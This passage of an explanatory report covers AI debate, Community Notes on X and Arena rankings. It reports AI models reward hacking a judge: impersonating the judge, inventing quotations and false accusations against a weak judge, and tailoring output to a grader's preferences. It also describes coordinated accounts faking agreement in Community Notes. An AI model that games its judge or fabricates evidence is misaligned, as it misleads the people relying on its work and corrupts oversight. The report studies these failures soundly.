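| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

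Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, though the first judge's gain fell to 7.3 points when it had simpler instructions. The differences for the last two judges could be due to chance.

In the three successful pairings, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before. When critics erred, they mostly endorsed wrong solutions and seldom invented faults in correct ones. A critic who must always attack can't endorse a wrong solution but has more reason to invent faults in a correct one.

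Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic writes. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's opinion. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment can't show which matters more, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule. But a forum can test for both conditions in advance, using questions with known answers. The first condition may also help explain why Carro and colleagues found no general benefit from debate for AI judges, which could already answer most of the questions correctly.

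Further rounds made almost no difference. In the three successful pairings, judges who read only the solution and the critic's opening agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who read the full debate. One independent criticism may be enough when the debaters haven't trained to beat the judge.

### Training debaters to win

A developer can use an AI judge's verdicts to train a debater. This is a form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, in which a model learns from the scores another model gives it. The danger is reward hacking, where the model finds ways to score well without doing the task well, for example by exploiting flaws in the judge (judge hacking).

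*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, tested whether a critic prevents this. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The training repeated these steps:

1. The model, playing Alice, receives a problem and writes a solution. The judge and the critic can't see her private reasoning.
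2. The same model, playing Bob, reads the solution and writes a short critique. He loses points for going over the word limit.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is right.
4. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.
5. The training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring solutions and critiques more likely. The judge never changes.

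The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. At its best, the model trained by debate solved 74.7% of new problems. A model trained without Bob peaked at 72.6%, and one trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

A larger difference appeared as training went on. Without Bob, the judge's scores kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell. Less than a third of the way through training, Alice was impersonating the judge or an imaginary critic in about 90% of her solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. Stable accuracy matters most where nobody knows the correct answers, because the developer can't tell when the scores have stopped reflecting accuracy and training should end.

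#### What the critic learned

In some runs, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. Early in training, he often conceded, but by the end he rarely did, because conceding earned him nothing. He learned to point out steps Alice had skipped and to quibble about the wording of problems.

Bob behaved worse in front of a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a reply undid much of the damage, and her accuracy came close to its level in debates with the ordinary judge. A reply added nothing with the ordinary judge, which agrees with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals. A right of reply seems to matter most when the judge can't detect a bluff on its own.

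In another test, Alice was told to give wrong answers. Early on, Alice sometimes revealed this by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end, Alice was solving problems normally, presumably because a correct solution was the easiest way to win. Bob, who was told to mislead the weakened judge, kept inventing errors because it worked. A forum therefore can't rely on instructions to keep debaters honest if dishonesty wins debates.

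*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues that had a less encouraging result. Debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Their model could already solve most of the problems, so it had less to gain from better mathematics. That may explain the different results, but the DeepMind researchers also think judge hacking is the likely outcome unless the rules restrict the debaters. Both studies used mathematics, where a false objection is easier to expose than in a dispute over what an hour of passengers' time is worth.

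#### Learning what the grader wants

A model can also learn to pursue whatever its grader prefers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026), Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers preferred another. Later versions more often did what the grader preferred.

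A debater trained to win might also tailor its speech to the judge. If it learns that the forum's judge gives higher scores to cautious language and many sources, it may produce both whether or not they help residents understand the bus lane. It would then give a different speech for the same claim if the judge scored speeches differently.

To check whether a debater is succeeding by suiting a particular AI judge, organisers can have other judges decide a random sample of its debates. If it wins 80% of those debates before the usual judge but only 55% before a panel of residents, that is probably the reason for much of its success. The residents could be mistaken, so the sample should include claims with known answers. Organisers could also change the AI judge from time to time without telling developers which model they will use next.

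### Referees that don't pick a winner

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's ambassador-at-large and former digital minister, wants AI systems to clarify disputes. In *AI Referees Can Help*, Tang (2026) argues that publicly available AI referees could get people arguing online to ask what is happening instead of which side everyone is on. In a talk on AI in public discussions, Tang compared such a system to "a glorified chess clock" and contrasted it with a ruler that replaces human judgment.

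The talk described an assembly on online fakes, held in 45 rooms of about ten people. The AI system showed participants how much they agreed on and how their ideas might fit together. It also helped the organisers produce a report the same day, a job that usually takes several days.

A referee can also translate between people who use different moral language. In Tang's example, one person defends a climate policy by citing the rights of future generations, and another speaks of the biblical duty to care for creation. Neither wants to adopt the other's outlook, but a good facilitator can show them that they are discussing the same policy.

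In the bus-lane debate, a referee might report that both sides accept the journey times, disagree about the effect of the closed stops, and have no reliable figures for lost trade. Residents would still have to decide whether to keep the lane. A wrong summary could mislead them, but the debaters could correct it before anyone voted.

At a Taiwan Foundation for Democracy event on 10 November 2026, an AI agent chaired a citizens' discussion about phones in schools. Its job was to run the meeting fairly, sort points of agreement from points of dispute as people spoke, and help the group reach a decision, according to 蕃新聞's *台灣民主基金會舉辦「AI審議」論壇* (2026). The report doesn't describe how well the agent did or what the citizens thought of it.

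The main objection to AI referees is that whoever runs them shapes the debate. If a referee summarizes a dispute over a bus lane as a question of minutes saved, it helps the bus company, even if every sentence in the summary is true. A baker's complaint about having nowhere to unload a van may be mentioned only under "other concerns". This influence is harder to notice than a biased verdict because there is no declared winner for the losing side to challenge.

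Tang says that without an organiser whom both sides consider neutral, people will claim that someone rigged the criteria. One answer is to publish the algorithm and require approval from people on opposing sides, as Community Notes does. Tang also argues that each community should adapt AI models to its own norms, because a few people at large technology companies can't anticipate every community's needs.

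Local control would take power from the technology companies, but it could give that power to the council that built the lane. Residents would need to see the referee's instructions and know who wrote them. The shopkeeper and the lane's defender should each be able to add a point the summary left out, in their own words and without the referee's permission.

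## Community Notes, where the public rates AI-written corrections

Community Notes is a system on the social network X. People and AI systems write short notes correcting misleading posts, with links to their sources, and volunteers decide which notes everyone sees. It began as a small experiment in January 2021, when X was called Twitter. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, according to the updated data in Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford's *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). It is the largest running system in which AI systems and people make sourced claims and the public judges them. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

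Unlike a debate, Community Notes has no set turns. The post makes a claim and a note challenges it. A contributor can also write a note arguing that the post needs no correction, but in practice only other contributors see such notes.

### From a flagged post to a published note

Suppose a post claims that the new bus lane has halved journey times. A reader uses X's "Request a Community Note" feature, or replies to the post by asking Grok, X's chatbot, whether the claim is true. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who all work on Community Notes for the company that runs X, describe what happens next in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026).

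1. The post enters the largest of four feeds that AI writers can read, which receives about 24,000 posts a day. As more users question the post, it moves into smaller feeds. The smallest receives about 430 a day.
2. An AI writer picks up the post, looks for evidence and decides whether to write a note. Human contributors can write one on any post at any time.
3. Contributors see the note, with a label if an AI system wrote it. They rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and can tick reasons such as good sources or biased language.
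4. An algorithm combines the ratings. If people who usually disagree find the note helpful, it appears under the post for everyone. If they agree that it is unhelpful, it stays hidden. Otherwise its status is "needs more ratings".

Most notes never get past the fourth step. According to DiResta's *Briefing* (2026), an article for the news site Indicator, 88% of notes are still waiting for a verdict, a share that has changed little in three years. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that even successful notes have typically appeared after about 80% of the activity on a post was over. Notes do have an effect once they appear. In one study that Miller and colleagues cite, reposts fell by 46% after a note was attached.

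Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) explain in *Community Notes* that new human contributors can only rate notes until they have helped five notes reach a verdict. After that, they can also write them. An AI writer must pass three tests on its 50 most recent notes. At least 95% of the notes must have links that open, and at least 98% must pass a harassment filter. Enough notes must also score well on a program that predicts whether raters will think each note addresses the post without adding opinion.

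None of the three tests checks whether the source supports the note, so the writer's own software and the raters have to do that. *World's First AI Community Note*, by an independent developer named Young, describes a bot that opens the page it has cited and has a language model check that the text supports the note.

After that, an AI writer's daily limit depends on its recent hit rate:

(approved notes − rejected notes) / (approved + rejected + undecided notes).

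The hit rate excludes undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with 14 approved notes, 4 rejected and 82 undecided has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit is 500. The formula rewards caution because each rejected note cancels out an approved one.

### The bridging algorithm

If a simple majority decided, whichever camp had more raters could publish whatever it liked. X instead uses a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favours content approved by people who usually disagree with each other. It is based on a formula for predicting each rating:

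predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A "helpful" rating counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The program adjusts all the numbers on the right-hand side until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It works out the viewpoints from the ratings alone, by finding which people tend to like the same notes. On X, negative viewpoint numbers mostly belong to people on the political left and positive ones to people on the right. A note can appear in public only if its helpfulness is above about 0.4.

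Suppose the post about the bus lane has two notes. The first reads, "The council is lying again. Its figures come from August." The second reads, "The average journey fell from 22 minutes to 20, according to the bus company's records." The same 100 people rate both notes. Ninety usually side against the council and have a viewpoint of −0.5. The other ten usually side with it and have a viewpoint of +0.5. The overall mean is 0.4, and everyone's leniency is 0.

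| | Council's opponents who find it helpful | Council's supporters who find it helpful | Total | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 | −1 | 0.1 |
| Second note | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first note, the formula predicts a rating of 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (−0.5 × −1) = 1 from the council's opponents and 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 + (0.5 × −1) = 0 from its supporters. Both predictions are right. Most of the opponents' enthusiasm comes from the shared viewpoint, so it adds little to the note's helpfulness. For the second note, the formula predicts 0.4 + 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.9 for both camps. Each note has 90 votes out of 100, but only the second appears.

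The real program also pulls every score toward zero, and a few ratings can't overcome that pull. In practice a note needs about ten ratings, including at least four helpful ones from each side. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) says X uses a single number for viewpoint because extra numbers might pick up differences in taste, such as a liking for jokes. But some subjects divide people in more than one way, and Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues cite evidence that the system may work less well on those.

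A one-evening debate has no rating history that organizers could use to infer residents' viewpoints. They could instead group residents by their first vote, and display a correction only if most people in each group accept it.

### Do raters prefer AI-written notes?

The best evidence comes from a field trial reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. A version of Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The system skipped 29% of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and 7% for lack of evidence. Li and Bakker compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

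The AI writer did worse than people on the simplest measure, the share of notes that appeared in public (13.07% compared with 18.02%). But its notes usually came later, because X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could respond immediately. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI writer submitted its own. The typical AI note also received fewer ratings than the typical human note (22 compared with 51), and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings.

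Li and Bakker therefore looked at individual ratings. On the scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones. The lead was about the same among left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. Li and Bakker's main statistical model, which uses exact viewpoints instead of three groups, implies that the lead disappears at a viewpoint of about +0.55 and that human notes score higher beyond that point. Since a note needs support from both sides, the large lead among left-leaning and neutral raters helps AI notes less than its size suggests.

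A second comparison used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, which largely removed lateness as a factor. AI notes were rated slightly more helpful, with an average of 0.21 against 0.18 for human notes. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the two ratings were equal 71% of the time. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% of these comparisons and the human note in 13.2%.

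R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, published by an American think tank in June 2026, seems to show a much larger advantage.

| | Li and Bakker | R Street Institute |
|---|---|---|
| AI notes | 1,614 from one writer | 31,464 from 24 accounts |
| Human notes | 1,332, on the same posts | About 392,000, on any post |
| AI notes that appeared | 13.07% | 18.0% |
| Human notes that appeared | 18.02% | 8.9% |

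Most of the contradiction comes from the figures for human-written notes. These notes did twice as well in Li and Bakker's sample as on X as a whole, probably because the sample contained only posts that many users had already questioned. Such posts attract raters. The R Street Institute compared AI notes on such posts with all human notes, including those on posts that hardly anyone saw.

The human total also includes notes arguing that a post is accurate, which AI writers can't submit. These made up 17.6% of human notes and almost never appear in public. Leaving them out would raise the human rate from 8.9% to about 10.9%, still far below the AI rate. Among notes that reached a verdict, raters approved 88.8% of the AI notes and 68.5% of the human ones. That comparison excludes notes that too few people rated, but it doesn't adjust for differences between the posts that the AI and human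 notes addressed.

In both studies, raters praised AI notes for their sources more often than human-written notes, and called them biased less often. Li and Bakker's AI writer cited the news agency Reuters in 7.7% of its notes, compared with 1.6% for people, who more often linked to other posts on X. But raters in both studies also complained more often that AI notes weren't needed. The R Street Institute describes an AI note that correctly explained where a meme character came from, under a post that was obviously a joke.

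### X becomes the main writer

AI writers took over much of the note-writing in less than a year. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reported that eight AI accounts were writing between 5% and 10% of the notes that appeared each day in November 2025. One of them, Zesty Walnut Grackle, was already the most prolific contributor, according to Mantzarlis's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (2025). In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI writers produced 50.3% of all visible notes, according to a count by Indicator, which believed that power was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers".

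Most of the notes came from X. Its engineers revealed this in September 2026, when they published their paper and the code for a system called Community Writer. That month, according to DiResta, six accounts using the system wrote more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all the notes that appeared.

Community Writer submits notes on only a small share of the posts it screens. Over four weeks in June 2026, its largest feed contained 682,889 posts. A program that predicts which posts will end up with an approved note kept 116,649. Two versions of Grok then searched the web and X and drafted notes for 76,787 of those. Further models rejected drafts that seemed unhelpful, poorly sourced or similar to recent failures, which left 8,981 posts with a submitted note. Raters approved notes on 946 posts, or about one in every 720 in the feed.

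The system also monitors ratings as they arrive and can withdraw a note after as few as three ratings. As a result, it wrote 41% of all proposed notes in June but used 22% of the raters' work. It produced 52% of the notes that appeared. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of visible notes rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026.

The researchers describe AI and human writers as complementary. Among posts with a visible note, 42% had no human note and 30% had no AI note. They take the first figure to mean that people saw the AI note, liked it and felt no need to write another. That may be true of some posts, but on others people may never have noticed the post or may have stopped writing notes, and the figure alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

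X says that its writer follows the same rules as everyone else's and uses only the public feeds. But outsiders have to pay for Grok and for searching X, which X's engineers can use for free, and few could afford to draft the roughly 240,000 notes that Community Writer drafted in June. New writers also start with the smallest feed, where a typical post is about ten hours old, compared with about three hours in the largest feed, which writers have to earn access to. Counting deleted notes, about 9% of the notes from X's accounts succeed. DiResta points out that other leading AI writers do about as well and some of the most prolific people do better. X's dominance therefore seems to come more from scale and speed than from better notes.

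The public still decides whether each note appears, but X now has a lot of influence over which notes the public can choose from. If X's models were less likely to draft corrections of one party's claims, the overall effect would be one-sided, as with an AI referee's selective summary. Publishing the code and data helps because outsiders can look for such a pattern.

#### Are people leaving?

The share of human writers who stay with Community Notes began falling before AI writers joined, though many people who care about the program worry that AI will drive humans away. Of the people who wrote notes in the first half of 2023, 46% were still writing a year later. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2024, 31% were, and AI writers joined only near the end of the period these figures cover. The R Street Institute found no fall in the number of human notes between September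 2025 and March 2026, when people wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 a month. But AI writers produced far fewer notes then than they do now, so this is weak evidence about the effect of X's system at its present size.

About nine notes in ten are never published, which might discourage the people who write them. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested this by comparing newcomers whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold with those whose first note fell just short. The two groups' notes were of nearly the same quality, so any difference in what they did next should come from publication. Having the first note published raised the chance of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 3 points to a rise of 24. Publication may encourage newcomers to write again, but this result doesn't establish that it does.

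Losing even a few people could harm Community Notes, since the most active 1% of writers have written 36% of the notes that appeared since 2024. X's engineers acknowledge that human writers also do well on fast-moving events and on subjects that need local knowledge. The system also depends on raters, whom AI writers cannot replace under the present rules. Collaborative notes, which X is piloting, are one way to keep people involved. An AI system drafts a note when users flag a post, and contributors' ratings and feedback help improve it, as *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes.

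### Faking agreement and blocking it

A bridging algorithm is harder to manipulate than a majority vote, because a thousand fake accounts that all rate alike add little to a note's helpfulness score. But the algorithm estimates people's viewpoints only from their ratings. A group could build up rating histories that make its accounts look like opponents and then have them all approve the same note. The algorithm would count this as agreement between opposing sides.

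Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, tested the idea in a simulation using real ratings from before February 2025. Their 100 simulated accounts reached most of the range of viewpoints. Among notes with at least ten ratings and below-average scores, the accounts could have pushed 7.0% over the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. If the accounts could have reached the most extreme viewpoints, the figure would have been 10.7%.

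They also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. On a graph with viewpoint along the bottom and rating up the side, the program draws the straight line that best fits the ratings. The note's helpfulness depends on the line's height at the middle, where viewpoint is zero. If all the raters so far are moderately left-wing and like the note, a rejection from someone on the far left pulls down the left end of the line, so the line slopes upward to the right. This raises the line at the middle, as though people between the camps would like the note even more.

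The simulation covered only the central formula, and X has other defences. Its software looks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes in the same way. It also recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that does badly on this test must collect more ratings. After the study, X added a check based on ratings it requests from contributors. If a note scores much worse among these contributors than among all raters, it doesn't appear. This should work because attackers can't choose whom X asks. If X asked a random 1% of raters, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to get the same number of votes into the sample.

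Blocking a good note may be easier than publishing a bad one, since each camp nearly has a veto. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated notes and raters, so they knew how helpful each note really was. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm hid 1.3% of the helpful ones. With honest raters but a realistic number of ratings per note, it hid more than 40%, so most of the loss came from having too few ratings.

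Then they added raters who deliberately marked down helpful notes. The code removes people who often disagree with the final verdicts, which worked while there were few of these raters. Once they made up about 12% of all raters and consistently marked down helpful notes, they began to determine the verdicts, and every note that appeared was unhelpful. In other simulations, groups of 5% to 20% could suppress helpful notes from one side.

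Sabotage on the larger scale would be difficult in practice. It would take more than 70,000 accounts, or 12% of the about 605,000 people who write or rate notes in a typical month. The simulation also left out several of X's defences. A group that cared about only a few notes might need far fewer people, and it wouldn't have to be organised, because ordinary supporters of a politician can block a correction by disliking it.

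Something like this may have happened in June 2026, after the primary for mayor of Los Angeles. A false rumour claimed that one candidate, Spencer Pratt, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that none of the fifty notes written to correct it appeared. The raters couldn't agree, although anyone could check the vote totals.

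### Is an approved note true?

The algorithm measures agreement, not accuracy, so researchers have to check the notes' accuracy against an outside standard. In the clearest comparison, medical professionals examined 205 notes about COVID-19 and found 97% accurate, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. *Needs More Ratings* cites another study in which notes and professional fact-checks agreed far more often than they disagreed. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) both cite findings from experiments outside X that a small, politically balanced group can come close to professional fact-checkers' accuracy.

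Some contributors copy from fact-checkers, which makes the agreement between the two less impressive. At least 5% of English notes link to a professional fact-check, as do 7% of notes that appeared. Fact-checkers and contributors also rarely examine the same posts. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) compared notes with replies in which users cited Snopes. On the few posts that had both, the two agreed much more often when the post was misleading than when it wasn't.

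Requiring approval from both camps can't prevent mistakes that both camps make. A realistic fake photograph of a flood could fool people on the left and the right equally, and so could a note that wrongly called a real photograph fake. AI writers seem to have no special skill at judging such images. The R Street Institute found that AI writers flagged manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people, but Li and Bakker's AI writer had little or no advantage with raters on posts about AI-generated content.

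Readers can infer much less from the absence of a note than from its presence. Stewart and colleagues cite a report on election misinformation in which 74% of accurate notes never appeared. Indicator examined a sample of posts from the 2024 US election day and found an approved note on only 29% of those that a fact-checker could have checked. A third of the approved notes were on posts with nothing to check.

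Readers also can't rely on Community Notes to learn that a post is true. *Fact-check?* (2026) searched more than three million notes and found only two that confirmed a post and still had "helpful" status, both from the 2021 trial. It found 267,538 "helpful" notes that criticised posts. When users asked Grok about a post, 51.4% of its true-or-false verdicts were "true". If the post about the bus lane has no note, it may be accurate, raters may disagree about it, or nobody may have checked it.

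#### AI notes and the facts

The medical comparison dates from 2024, before AI writers joined, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of AI notes. Li and Bakker, like the R Street Institute, measured whether raters approved of AI notes, not whether the notes were accurate. X trained one of its models on past ratings, so the model may have learned to please raters, much as a debater can learn to please its judge.

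Some evidence suggests that raters catch obvious errors. CJR found one AI note written as if Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in 2021 and another that called the sitting president a private citizen, and raters approved neither. Errors about recent or local events are harder to catch, partly because AI writers can't always reach the best source. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) explains that many state and local government websites block automated visitors, so the bot often had to wait for a journalist to repeat what an election official had already published.

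Researchers could measure how accurate AI notes are by drawing a few hundred at random from each group (approved, rejected and undecided) and having experts check them without knowing who wrote each note or how people had rated it. They could do the same for human notes on the same posts. The undecided notes matter most because they are by far the largest group and nobody knows how many of them are good corrections.

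Hidden notes can also do harm. In October 2025, the AI writer Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note stating that a video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017, but the video was new. Raters never approved the note, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread across X. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a post that he later deleted. Zesty Walnut Grackle eventually corrected itself in another note, which included a screenshot of its mistake.

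## Rankings built from public votes

On X, notes compete for a place under a single post. A forum that holds thousands of contests can also combine the results into a ranking, which gives companies a reason to build AI systems that rank highly. The best evidence on the effects of this incentive comes from Arena, a website that ranks language models by public vote.

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that it was also called LMArena. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for the left answer, the right answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, as BotBicker does. The models compete but don't reply to each other, so they aren't debating.

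By August 2024, the site had recorded about 1.8 million of these contests. Arena now earns money by selling evaluations to businesses, including the companies whose models it ranks.

### How votes become ratings

Arena gives each model a rating, R, and predicts the result of a contest between models A and B from the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

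If A leads by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Since 10^−0.25 is about 0.56, A should win 1/1.56, or about 64%, of the votes, ignoring ties. With a 400-point lead, A should win about 91%.

A program adjusts all the ratings together until the predictions fit the votes as closely as possible. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Arena originally used Elo, a similar system from chess. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating wouldn't change them.

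The method can compare models that have never debated each other. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should win about 76% of its debates with C. This works only if one number describes a model's strength well enough. If one debater is excellent on statistics and another on law, their ratings will depend on how many debates the forum holds on each subject. A debater that leaves before the mix changes will keep an outdated rating.

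### Publishing the best of many versions

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about 2 million contests and 243 models. They found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under anonymous labels, then publish the score of only the version they chose to release. Between January and March 2025, Meta tested 27 versions and Google tested 10. The researchers found no private tests by academic labs. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies and submits its own models to Arena.

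Choosing the best score is a problem even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each has a true rating of 1,200, but a test based on a limited number of votes is equally likely to come out 10 points too high or 10 too low. A company that tests one version will get 1,200 on average. If it tests two, both will come out low only one time in four, so the better score will average 1,205. Real errors vary in size. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the averages are:

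| Equally good versions tested | Average of the highest score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 |
| 5 | 1,212 |
| 10 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 1,220 |

A model with a 20-point lead over another wins only about 53% of the votes between them, but it can rank several places higher when models are closely matched. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between the two copies.

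Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was due to chance. That is true, but a company that can choose between two scores can pick the one that chance made higher. Arena also estimated that private testing adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions.

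The two estimates differ mainly because they assume different amounts of variation between scores. By the calculation above, a gain of 11 points from 50 tests would require a standard deviation of about 5 points, while a gain of 50 points from 20 tests would require about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had picked their figure arbitrarily. The researchers' simulation also allowed some versions to be better than others, and choosing a better version is not cheating. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is good.

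However, the "best" version is the one Arena's voters like most, and a company's customers may get a different one. In April 2025, Arena said the Llama 4 model Meta had entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena added the publicly available version to its site and said Meta should have made the customization clearer.

Arena also disputed the claim that its testing policy was secret or favoured large companies. It had published rules for anonymous testing in March 2024, and it said that large labs test more models because they develop more. But in its reply, it promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every company may test several versions, which suggests that the old policy had not made this clear. In an earlier response, Arena stressed that it published only the score of the model a company released. Willison pointed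 out that this missed the main objection, because a company could see all the scores before deciding which model to release.

#### What has changed

Since September 2025, Arena has labelled the scores of anonymously tested models "preliminary" until they receive enough votes after release. New votes gradually reduce any error caused by early luck. If a model's score was 20 points too high after 3,000 votes and the next 3,000 are accurate, the combined score will be about 10 points too high. A score based only on the new votes would not include the earlier error.

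Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several versions of a model, see the results privately and withdraw a version. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each company to perhaps three versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither rule, so companies can still use the site to find out what voters like. It now publishes a list of retired models, and it gives less weight to contests between models that appear often.

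Companies can also learn from the questions visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%. To test how useful this data could be, they trained three copies of a small model on different mixtures and compared them with a Llama model on 500 difficult Arena questions. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 66.5% and 65.9%, so the Arena data had helped with Arena's questions but not more widely. Arena objected that an AI judge had decided the comparisons, so they can't show how far the model would rise in a public vote.

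### Long answers, bold type and a cheerful tone

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used an AI system to compare pairs of Arena answers on a list of traits, then measured how strongly each trait was associated with winning. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no connection, structured formatting scored 0.17 and greater length 0.16. Being more factually correct scored 0.11, about the same as sounding more confident (0.10). Answers that were more concise or admitted more uncertainty tended to lose. If a debate audience voted the same way, a debater would lose votes for saying that the August bus figures prove little.

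Tone also affects how people vote. In an analysis by Arena, answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, the result we would expect from a 100-point lead in the ratings. Tone may not account for that whole lead, because the positive answers may have been better in other ways. Voters also preferred very negative answers to neutral ones, perhaps because some visitors ask a model to make fun of them.

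#### Correcting for style

In August 2024, Arena's developers introduced a statistical correction, which Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain. They added differences in style to the rating formula. With length alone, the formula can be written as

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A − s × d)/400)),

where d is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their total length, and s is the value of length in rating points. The program estimates s from the votes along with the ratings.

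Suppose A's answers have 600 words and B's have 400, so d is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If s is 200, A's extra length gives it a 40-point advantage, enough to win about 56% of the votes. If A wins 56%, the correction gives the two models equal ratings. The actual correction also covers headings, bold type and lists, but length had the largest effect. When Arena first applied the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell below most of the leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

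Correcting for style can change a ranking substantially. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent studied Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government, in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026). On 27 July 2026, turning on the site's style correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

The researchers also made their own correction for formatting, length and language, using about 127,000 votes on 116 models. It moved 36 models by at least ten places, though individual effects were modest. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in the amount of bold type went with 11% higher odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 52.6%. The link was much weaker when users had continued the conversation before voting. It might therefore also be weaker in debates with several rounds, but users chose whether to continue, so the longer conversations may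 differ in other ways.

Correcting a ranking for formatting doesn't necessarily improve it. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the original and corrected rankings with seven tests of ability, such as science and programming questions. The corrected ranking was no closer to any of them, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. A good explanation may need more words and clear headings, so the correction can remove some of a model's real strength along with the voters' bias. To separate strength from bias, researchers would have to show people the same content in different styles.

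In a debate forum, plain formatting and word limits, which also help with AI judges, would reduce the problem among human voters, but tone could still influence them.

### Voters who become harder to please

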